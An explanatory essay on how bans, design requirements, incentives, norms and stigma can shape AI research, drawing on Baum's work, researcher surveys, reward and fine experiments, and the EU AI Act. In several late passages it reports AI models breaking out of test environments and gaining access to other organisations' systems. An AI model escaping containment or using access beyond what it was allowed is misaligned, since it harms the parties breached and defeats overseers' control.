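# Bans, design rules, norms and stigma as ways to shape AI research

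## Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

The researchers and engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide which problems to work on, which designs to pursue and how much testing to do before release. Governments, funders, employers and fellow scientists can influence those decisions. Some measures, such as bans, safety requirements, fines and grants, come from outside the research community. Others work within it by shaping what researchers want and what they expect of one another.

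Such tools matter because a safe design protects nobody if developers pick a different one. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) separates the technical challenge of developing safe and beneficial designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them, and addresses only the second. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation. The paper, published online in September 2016 and in print in November 2017, covers the AI of its day, such as self-driving cars and military drones, as well as possible future systems far more intelligent than people.

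Baum complained that the field concentrated on making AI more capable and paid little regard to its effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had already made a similar point in its *AI Open Letter*, observing that research had gone largely into techniques "neutral with respect to purpose" and asking for more work on making systems robust and beneficial. One signatory, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, conceded that the request might look odd. "Who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" asked Sandberg (2015) in *Artificial intelligence*, before pointing out that the field's focus had traditionally been elsewhere. On that account, the problem was neglect more than opposition. A fine makes sense against people who refuse to do something, but people who have never given it much thought may only need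 someone they respect to raise it.

Baum divides measures for shaping AI research into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures impose constraints or incentives on researchers to change what they do, whether or not they want to change. Intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers themselves want to pursue safe and beneficial designs.

### Constraints and incentives

A constraint forbids or requires a kind of research or design. One example is the ban that campaigners want on lethal autonomous weapons, which could kill without human oversight. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) recounts that the European Commission's draft of the EU's AI Act, proposed in 2021, prohibited AI systems that engage in certain forms of manipulation, exploitation, indiscriminate surveillance and social scoring. A minimum safety standard for every system is also a constraint, because it removes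 the option of building below the standard.

An incentive rewards or penalises a choice but leaves people free to make it. *Aligned with Whom* (2022), a paper on making AI serve society as well as its operators, gives the example of software that tracks individuals. Tracking intrudes on privacy but has some uses, which a ban would also end. A tax or user fee could reduce tracking to a more desirable level, and the government could give the revenue to the people harmed. A tax is therefore more suitable than a ban when society wants to reduce an activity rather than eliminate it.

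A tax like that would fall on the companies that deploy the software and affect researchers only through their employers. Grants act more directly. Elon Musk put $10 million into research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Leverhulme Foundation followed with $15 million, according to the Future of Life Institute. Scientists had to propose work that fitted the purpose of such grants to receive them, but could carry on with other work if they preferred.

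Baum points out a limit on incentives that has no close parallel in ordinary pollution or consumer policy. Penalties on finished products rest on the assumption that payment can make up for the damage. If the product is an AI system capable of catastrophe, no penalty may be large enough, and in the extreme case nobody would be left alive to impose it. Incentives for such systems have to take effect earlier, while people are still choosing what to build.

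Extrinsic measures also generally need someone to check compliance and punish breaches, because whoever imposes them usually assumes that designers would not choose the beneficial design on their own. Rewards make compliance easier to check, because a group that has earned a reward will come forward to claim it, while a group that faces a penalty has reason to hide.

### Measures aimed at what researchers want

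Baum uses the term "dedicated intrinsic measure" for an effort made solely to change motives. Baum's examples include social norms, respected messengers, framing and stigma.

A social norm is a shared belief in a group about what its members do (a descriptive norm) or ought to do (an injunctive norm). In an AI laboratory, "everyone here tests for dangerous behaviour before release" expresses a descriptive norm, and "nobody should release a system without testing it" an injunctive one. The two can differ, as when people agree that testing is a duty but skip it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise Baum's suggestions for building such norms, which are to enlarge the groups of AI researchers who openly promote safe AI and to hold conferences and meetings on that theme. Campaigners can also ask researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, then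 remind them when they fall short. The discomfort of acting against their own words, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, may lead some researchers to believe what they said.

Respected messengers matter because researchers listen to some people more than others. An open letter signed by AI scientists might carry more weight with other AI scientists than the same text from a ministry.

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize. According to Everitt, Lea and Hutter, Baum mainly objects to framing AI development as a winner-take-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Although a race implies a winner, a fast one that puts safety second is likely to end with a very unsafe AGI. Baum also wants campaigners to treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to tell them that attention to safety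 does not threaten their jobs. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) makes a somewhat similar appeal. It describes AI's energy demands and the growing control of large technology companies, then, without accusing scientists, urges them not to accept harm as inevitable and tells them that they can steer AI onto a better path.

Stigma is disapproval of a line of research that lowers the standing of those who pursue it. Baum would direct it at AI that is not beneficial. The essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* describes a much broader stigma that makes all AI research taboo. It forecasts that regulation would delay research weakly and that stigma could delay it strongly. The backlash had not happened, so the forecast illustrates the idea but does not measure how strong the effect would be.

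### How researchers react to a rule

Baum treats people's responses to rules imposed by others as a subject in its own right, and calls them the intrinsic aspects of extrinsic measures. For example, a ban is an extrinsic measure, and researchers' resentment or approval of it is an intrinsic aspect that can determine whether it works.

His example of a favourable reaction is the law that makes dog owners clean up after their dogs. Such laws generally succeed although the authorities rarely enforce them. But a pavement is a public place, and a neighbour may well see an owner who walks away from the mess, even if the police never do. The example shows that a rule can work without much official enforcement, but not that it can work without onlookers. Outsiders see far less of what happens on a company's own computers than neighbours see of a street.

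Baum uses flag burning as an example of the opposite reaction. Some people believe that a constitutional amendment against it in the United States would lead to more flag burning, because the ban would turn the act into a protest against government repression of free speech. Baum reports this only as a belief some people hold, and the country has never adopted such an amendment. He uses the example to illustrate how a prohibition can change what an act means. Similarly, if a government forbade researchers to publish a certain kind of AI model, some could conceivably publish one to make a point about scientific freedom.

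Flag burning is Baum's example of a measure that backfires. A measure backfires if it produces a worse outcome than if nobody had taken it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report Baum's worry that regulation could backfire by leading AI researchers to look for ways around it. Evasion alone would not make a rule backfire. Suppose a rule requires safety tests for every system above a certain size, and a laboratory builds one just below that size. If the laboratory would have skipped the tests anyway, the rule has only failed to help. But if the laboratory also stops publishing details of its work to avoid the regulator's attention, the rule may have done harm, because outsiders may know less than they did before it existed.

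Two reactions that psychologists study by experiment could produce such results. Reactance is the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels someone has taken away or threatened. Crowding out occurs when an outside reward or penalty weakens a person's own motive. For example, an engineer who tests carefully out of conscience might start to see testing as a paid extra once each test earns a bonus, and lose interest when the bonus ends. The more obvious danger is reactance with constraints, which remove an option outright, and crowding out with incentives.

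Incentives can also meet resistance. Baum recalls that American environmentalists long favoured pollution taxes to appeal to industries that did not want constraints. Industry has largely avoided the taxes as well.

### Where the distinction blurs

Baum treats stigma as both an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure. He lists it among the dedicated intrinsic measures in a plain-language summary of the paper. In a note to the paper itself, he classes social sanctions as extrinsic because they are an incentive that uses a social penalty, but adds that they can also cultivate norms. Both classifications can be right within the same laboratory. Stigma works extrinsically on a scientist who drops a project because colleagues would stop inviting her to collaborate, and who would resume it if they changed their minds. It has worked intrinsically on her office mate if he has come to share the colleagues'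 view and no longer wants to do the work.

The same doubt applies to the use of allies, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter list among Baum's intrinsic approaches. Car manufacturers and the military want safe AI, and researchers want to satisfy them. The reason given is access to their funding and research opportunities, so the arrangement looks much like an incentive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* blurs the categories in its wording. It draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of three valuable technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all, and concludes that social norms can create strong "disincentives", a word associated with fines. The author warns that parts of the analysis are very speculative.

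The line between extrinsic and intrinsic constraints can also blur. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter in favour of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute likens them to the biologists and chemists who supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Such a ban is extrinsic in form, but it does not rest on the usual premise that the people it binds are unwilling to comply. A researcher may be willing to avoid weapons work and still want a law because it would also bind less scrupulous people.

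One way to test whether a measure has changed people's motives is to see whether the behaviour continues when nobody is watching or paying. If a laboratory keeps running its safety tests after the grant has ended and the inspector has left, it has probably adopted the motive as its own. If the tests stop, the measure was working as a constraint or an incentive, whatever its designers called it. The effect of stigma can be tested when a scientist moves to an employer whose projects are secret, because her former colleagues can no longer see what she does.

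The test can be hard to apply because scientists who publish nearly always have an audience, so there may be few unobserved cases to examine. A practice may also survive out of habit, or because the testing software already exists and takes almost no effort to run. A measure that fails the test may still be worth having, because a safety rule that works only under inspection is useful while inspections continue.

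### How far Baum's argument reaches

Baum argues that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones, although earlier research had dealt mainly with the latter. He names one notable exception, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had stressed the need to change "how practitioners define what they do". Baum's main reason is that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. This gives anyone drafting a rule good reason to study the people it will bind. It gives less support to the idea that norms, framing or stigma would change AI designs by themselves, which needs separate evidence.

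Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe Baum as wary of regulation and say he thinks intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective, either alone or combined with extrinsic ones. Baum's own wording is milder. In his abstract, he calls intrinsic measures "at least as important", and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes him as saying that, given the stakes, "all effective measures for promoting beneficial AI should be pursued", which does not rule out an effective ban.

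Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Baum says there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI, so he drew on better-studied subjects such as environmental protection. His references include work on water conservation, climate communication and tax compliance. Some of this should carry over, because people in other fields also resent clumsy rules. But a householder can decide to take shorter showers without anyone's permission and gives up very little, whereas an AI researcher who decides against a design may have to persuade an employer, and may see a competitor build it anyway. The environmental studies are therefore better evidence that people's reactions matter than of how much a change in researchers' attitudes would achieve.

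The Future of Life Institute helped pay for Baum's paper, but its later statement, *Our Position on AI*, calls regulatory intervention "the only mechanism" that can deliver the necessary transparency, oversight and safeguards. The institute argues that AI companies acknowledge the dangers and still carry on at an increasing pace. If so, professed concern has not been enough, and more of it may not help. Baum could fairly reply that a regulator still depends on whether engineers follow the spirit of a rule or look for gaps in it. The disagreement is largely about how much individual researchers decide and how much their employers decide for them.

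Which appeals persuade researchers also depends on why they develop AI. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes an "intellectualist" faction, which develops AI for intellectual reasons, from people who develop it for the benefit of society. An appeal to public benefit gives the second group a reason they already accept, but intellectualists may need to hear that safe design is also a fascinating problem.

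## What moves AI researchers, and what rewards and fines do to it

Several groups shape an AI system before anyone uses it. Researchers choose problems and approaches. Laboratory leaders decide which projects get computing power and when a product is ready for release. Investors and grant-makers decide which teams have the money to continue, and conference reviewers decide which papers earn their authors credit. These groups want different things, so a reward or fine that sways one may have little effect on another.

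*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, distinguishes who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. In a large AI company, these may well be different people. An engineer can feel obliged to run another month of tests but have no power to delay the launch.

### Who decides what gets built

Even leaders of AI companies describe themselves as constrained. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They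 did not ask any company to slow down.

Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes.

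There is reason to discount these statements somewhat. A leader who blames competition for the pace of work escapes blame for it, and the July statement doesn't bind any of the companies whose staff signed it. Signing may have felt riskier for ordinary employees than for leaders. A copy of the list saved by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on the day of publication shows 1,134 signers, 267 of whom withheld their names. Some of those 267 may have feared trouble at work, while others may have just disliked publicity.

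Investors also put pressure on the laboratories. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. A start-up founder told them that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and so have to show investors growing revenue. A researcher who wants to hold a model back therefore has to contend with the laboratory's need for money as well as with her manager.

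### What researchers say about risk and rules

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe the survey they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* is the largest of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4.3% of those invited gave usable responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results reflect the views of academics more than those of staff at AI companies.

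About 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their biggest worry, about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and another 4% named keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry.

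The answers about responsibility matter more to someone choosing a measure. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, but nearly a quarter of the written worries were about what users do with the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers split the moral work, answering for the research themselves and leaving its uses to the rest of society. Researchers may therefore readily agree with an appeal to responsibility but change little, unless it names something they personally control. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the same survey, found that researchers would rather involve the public late in the process than early. The main design choices may already have been made by then.

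About half of respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to influence researchers by appealing to their conscience, because people who think a system will arrive whatever they do have less reason to turn down the chance to build it.

Field and colleagues got much more worried answers. Of their 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the team had sought out people who worked at leading laboratories or had written about AI that improves itself, and only 25 of the 182 people they approached agreed to talk. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how common such views are among AI researchers, though they are a good source of the reasons behind them.

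The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One company scientist thought verifying that everyone was complying would be "a nightmare". Another expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Almost all interviewees favoured making companies disclose more about what they are doing.

Opposition to bans also appears in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers the narrower subject of AI that might have experiences of its own. Roughly 250 AI researchers rated each proposal on a scale where zero was neutral. A government ban averaged −0.91, and permanent government inaction averaged −1.17. Researchers were close to neutral on regulating AI of this kind now (−0.09), while members of the public favoured it (0.81). Researchers most supported safeguards that developers would put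 in place themselves (0.79), which could reflect either knowledge of the technology or a wish to be left alone.

An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, covered 524 people who had published at the top conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work such as logistics. A strong majority wanted safety research to get more priority and institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication. So a community that dislikes general bans can still support a narrow limit on a use it finds repugnant.

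In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for forecasts, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The typical answer in the 2022 round of the survey was 5%, according to Fortune (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The two results can still both be true, because a person may put a 5% chance on catastrophe and worry more, day to day, about fake news.

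O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise other recent surveys. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. All these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan reports that alarm was widespread inside AI laboratories afterwards, so the figures may understate how worried their staff are now.

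### Curiosity, status, pay and mission

Many AI researchers are drawn to the field by its intellectual problems, and science rewards that interest. Baum (2018) distinguishes people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from those who do so to benefit society, and gives the example of the US National Science Foundation, which judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". Scientists often treat broader impacts as less important, while intellectual merit wins grants and space in top journals. Researchers can therefore follow their curiosity and advance their careers with the same work. Baum does not ask them to give up either, because work can be both intellectually advanced and good for society.

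Concern for status can push researchers in opposite directions in different workplaces. Baum quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson on colleagues who avoided work on advanced future AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". In 2025, a PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who talked about AI rapidly improving itself could get "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers reported that their leaders encouraged such conversations. Some of the difference arises because strong believers often leave universities for company laboratories. A campaigner who tells academics that discussing runaway AI will make them look forward-thinking has misjudged what their colleagues admire.

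The best evidence on how scientists weigh pay, the motive outsiders tend to assume, comes from biology. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) tests whether scientists accept lower wages in return for taking part in science. Comparing salaries between scientists is misleading, because the ablest may get offers that are both better paid and freer. The paper therefore compares the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received at the same time. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less on average. The result held for non-academic jobs alone, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

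The 25% discount reflects more than love of science, because publications also build a reputation that can raise later pay. It was also measured among biologists two decades ago, so it can't be assumed to hold at AI companies, where salaries and secrecy may be quite different. Still, it shows that employers can attract scientists with the chance to publish as well as with money. If AI laboratories keep more of their work secret, as O'Donovan and colleagues expect, they will be less able to do so.

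A researcher's sense of mission can matter more to them than their job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, according to Axios. Fortune covered his resignation as a warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. Resigning is stronger evidence of a motive than a survey answer. But a researcher who leaves can no longer argue for a safer design from inside the company, and the replacement may care less about safety.

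All four motives let outsiders influence AI only while its development depends on human researchers. One former laboratory scientist suggested to Field and colleagues that, once AI can do research, $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If anything like that happens, companies will have fewer people to please, and measures that work through researchers' motives will have less effect.

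### What payment did to puzzle-solvers

Suppose a funder offers money for safety work to a researcher who already cares about safety. The psychologist Edward Deci doubted the common-sense prediction that she would then have two reasons to do the work instead of one. Most psychologists around 1970 would have accepted that prediction, because the dominant school explained behaviour by its external rewards and punishments, as Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) recall in *Beyond Reinforcement*.

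In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci (1971) ran two laboratory experiments with 24 participants each and a smaller field experiment. In the first, students spent three one-hour sessions on consecutive days with the Soma puzzle, a set of blocks that fit together into different shapes. One group was paid for solving puzzles in the second session only, and the other was never paid. In each session, the experimenter also left the students alone for a while, free to continue with the puzzle or do something else. The time they spent on the puzzle during this period measured their interest in it without pay.

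Deci compared how interest changed in the two groups between the first session, before any payment, and the third, after payment had ended. The paid students tended to lose interest relative to the others. In the second laboratory experiment, Deci used praise instead of money, and interest tended to rise.

With so few participants, these experiments mostly raised a question. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies to answer it. They expressed each effect as *d*, the gap between the average of the rewarded group and that of the unrewarded group, in standard deviations. The effects on what people did when free to choose were:

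| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Payment for working on the task | −0.40 |
| Payment for finishing it | −0.36 |
| Payment for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

A *d* of −0.40 would put the average paid person at about the 34th percentile of the unpaid group. That is a moderate shift, and many paid participants would still have shown more interest than many unpaid ones. Rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was, with a *d* of −0.15 for rewards given for working on it and −0.17 for rewards given for finishing it. Tangible rewards also tended to do more harm to children than to college students. AI researchers are older than both groups and have chosen their work as a career.

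Other psychologists disputed the general conclusion. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce had already combined the available studies in 1994 and judged the effect minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron and Pierce responded with a new analysis and again concluded that rewards do not generally harm motivation. They did find harm on interesting tasks when people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they performed. On dull tasks, rewards increased interest.

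The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides think that praise helps and that advance payment just for taking part in something enjoyable can hurt. They disagree about payment for good performance, which Deci and colleagues found harmful and the critics found harmless or helpful. This leaves the effect of safety prizes in dispute, because a prize is usually a payment for good performance.

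### What a fine did to late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the effect of a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks the economists only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

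| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, so the measure backfired.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. One is about social norms. Parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, and felt they should not take advantage of her. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, and a cheap one, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. When the fine was removed, parents went on treating her time as a service.

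The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness, rather than crowding out a motive. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who came late, so fear of something serious, such as losing their child's place, may have kept them punctual. Parents learned from the fine that the centre was lenient, and they still knew this after the centre removed it.

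Some fines could still work under either explanation, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough one would. In a related experiment, they paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. The group that also got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than a group that got only the flat fee.

By contrast, late pick-ups fell in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine after it began charging parents for them at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. They went from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The town consulted parents before setting the charge, and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The charge rose with the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for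 the success. But the town introduced them all at once and at every centre, so nobody can tell which of them mattered, or how much lateness would have changed without the charge.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and showed no sign of the moral shift that Gneezy and Rustichini had proposed. Imagining a fine is different from living with one for twelve weeks, so this does not overturn the original result, but it does make that result look more like a product of particular circumstances than a general rule about how fines work.

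### When a reward supports a motive

The experiments give a rough idea of when money can motivate people without weakening their conscience. A reward is least risky when the task is dull, because there is little enjoyment to lose. It is also safer when it shows people that they did something well, as praise does. The risk is greatest when people expect payment simply for doing what they already liked doing.

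Both the size of a penalty and the message around it seem to matter. A small fixed charge encourages people to pay and carry on. A charge is harder to treat as a price if it grows with the offence and is not the worst possible consequence. The Asnières case also suggests that people keep their sense of duty more easily when they have helped to write the rule and know whom the offence hurts, though one town is weak evidence.

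Payment can crowd out a researcher's concern for safety only if she already has some. The loss of motivation in Deci's experiments appeared after the payments had stopped, so a funder who intends to keep paying has less reason to fear it than one who plans a three-year programme and hopes the habit will last after it ends.

### Safety prizes, grant conditions and fines on developers

None of these experiments involved people who build AI, so applying them to AI is inference.

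Many researchers would enjoy searching for dangerous behaviour in a model as a puzzle, so offering a cash prize for it in advance could reduce their enthusiasm. A funder might lower that risk by paying only for high-quality findings and having respected researchers choose the winners, so that the award carries praise as well as money. A prize could also attract researchers who had never worked on safety, which might outweigh some loss of enthusiasm among those already in the field. Ordinary payment should be safe for repeating the same checks on every new version of a model, because few people do that for pleasure.

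Unlike Deci's payments, which rewarded solved puzzles, a grant usually pays for time to work. The conditions attached to it need more care. If a funder requires a paragraph on social impact, applicants may write it and carry on as before, much like the scientists Baum describes, who rank broader impacts below intellectual merit. Requiring a safety result good enough to publish would also appeal to their curiosity and desire for status. Stern's study of biologists suggests that employers could also recruit safety researchers by guaranteeing their freedom to publish, and perhaps save on salaries.

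In the day-care studies, the parent who came late also paid the fine, but when an AI company is fined, the shareholders pay for choices made by engineers and managers. A company feels no guilt that a fine could remove, and its managers may well compare the fine with the revenue they would give up by delaying a release. If the fine is small and fixed, they know what unsafe work will cost, and a conscientious engineer may conclude that the law treats it as an ordinary business expense. A regulator could avoid some of this by making penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach and keeping the power to halt a project in reserve. It would still need inspections, since a company can hide a breach more easily than a parent can hide a late arrival.

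A fine can also strengthen a motive that an employer has been overriding. An engineer who wants another month of testing has a better argument if skipping the tests would cost the company more than the delay. If every competitor faces the same penalty, her manager can less easily reply that a rival will release first.

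## Writing a ban or a design requirement

Whoever drafts a ban or design requirement must decide what to restrict, what triggers the rule, who is exempt, how to check compliance and what the penalty is. The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, illustrates these decisions. It also shows how events can surprise a drafter. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

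### What to restrict

A rule against a harmful AI system can apply at several stages. It can forbid people to investigate an idea, publish it, train a model with it, build in a certain design feature or capability, or use the finished system for a certain purpose. A rule that applies early can prevent more harm, but it also stops more harmless work, because nobody yet knows what the idea will be good for. A rule about use is easier to limit to harmful cases, but it may come too late if thousands of people have already downloaded the model.

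Democracies have mostly regulated how scientists work, for example by protecting patients and laboratory animals, rather than which questions they may study. The AI Act largely keeps to this tradition. The bans on manipulative and exploitative AI that the Commission proposed in 2021 are now law, in Article 5. They cover marketing, putting into service or using such systems (*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur), but not studying them.

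The two newest bans are narrowly drafted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added them in July, and they have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Many ordinary image generators could produce either, so a ban on the capability might have outlawed much of the technology. Instead, a company may not release a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make the material. The preamble adds that companies may keep developing the technical ability to generate images.

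The clause about missing safeguards is a design requirement. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, so the standard rises as techniques improve, without a new vote. The clause doesn't prescribe a particular filter, so an engineer can't check her system against a list and know that it passes. The two new bans depend on safeguards and, for intimate images, on consent. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, is therefore wrong to describe all ten banned practices as having no route to compliance, whatever safeguards or consent a company obtains.

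Universities and funders can write restrictions too. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that they set up bodies with the power to veto the transfer of research to the military or its deployment, but not inquiry or publication. They argue that ethics statements seldom stop anything because so many people share the responsibility. In their mathematical model, a chain of six people or institutions leaves only about 13% of responsibility enforceable, and a veto raises that to 100%. But the model assumes the 100% figure, so the comparison illustrates the proposal without testing it. A veto on transfer also does little to control the use of a method that has already been published.

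### What triggers the rule

A good trigger is easy for an inspector to observe and closely related to the danger, though few things are both. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but an inspector can fairly easily establish how much computing went into training it, since large training runs need thousands of expensive chips.

The AI Act lets developers train general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but it places extra duties on those who do. They must test whether their models can be made to misbehave, assess and reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

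A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, using a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward N.

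Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 12 times the Act's threshold.

The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If it falls *g*-fold a year, a capability that needs *C* compute today will need *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

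| Years after the first model | Operations needed if compute falls 3-fold a year | Operations needed if compute falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

An equally capable model falls below the threshold after log 12 ÷ log *g* years, or about two years and three months at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one. The bottom right figure is implausible as a forecast because it assumes that very fast progress never slows. But even the slow rate would make the threshold obsolete well within one five-year term of the European Parliament.

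The regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, and Article 51 of the Act lets the European Commission do so as algorithms improve. To catch the same capability after three years at the slow rate, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³, and it would then also catch developers whose less efficient models pose no great threat. Barnett also points out that some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, and training compute does not measure that later computing. A compute threshold can therefore help regulators decide which models to examine, but it is a poor substitute for the examination.

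### Who is exempt

The Act contains two exemptions for research, both reproduced in *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

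Under the Act's preamble, exempt research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. So until a model is released, the Act relies largely on the norms of the people working on the model, plus any other applicable laws.

Exempting tests from a rule makes sense as long as the AI stays inside the test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent both companies requests for information. The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,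 2026).

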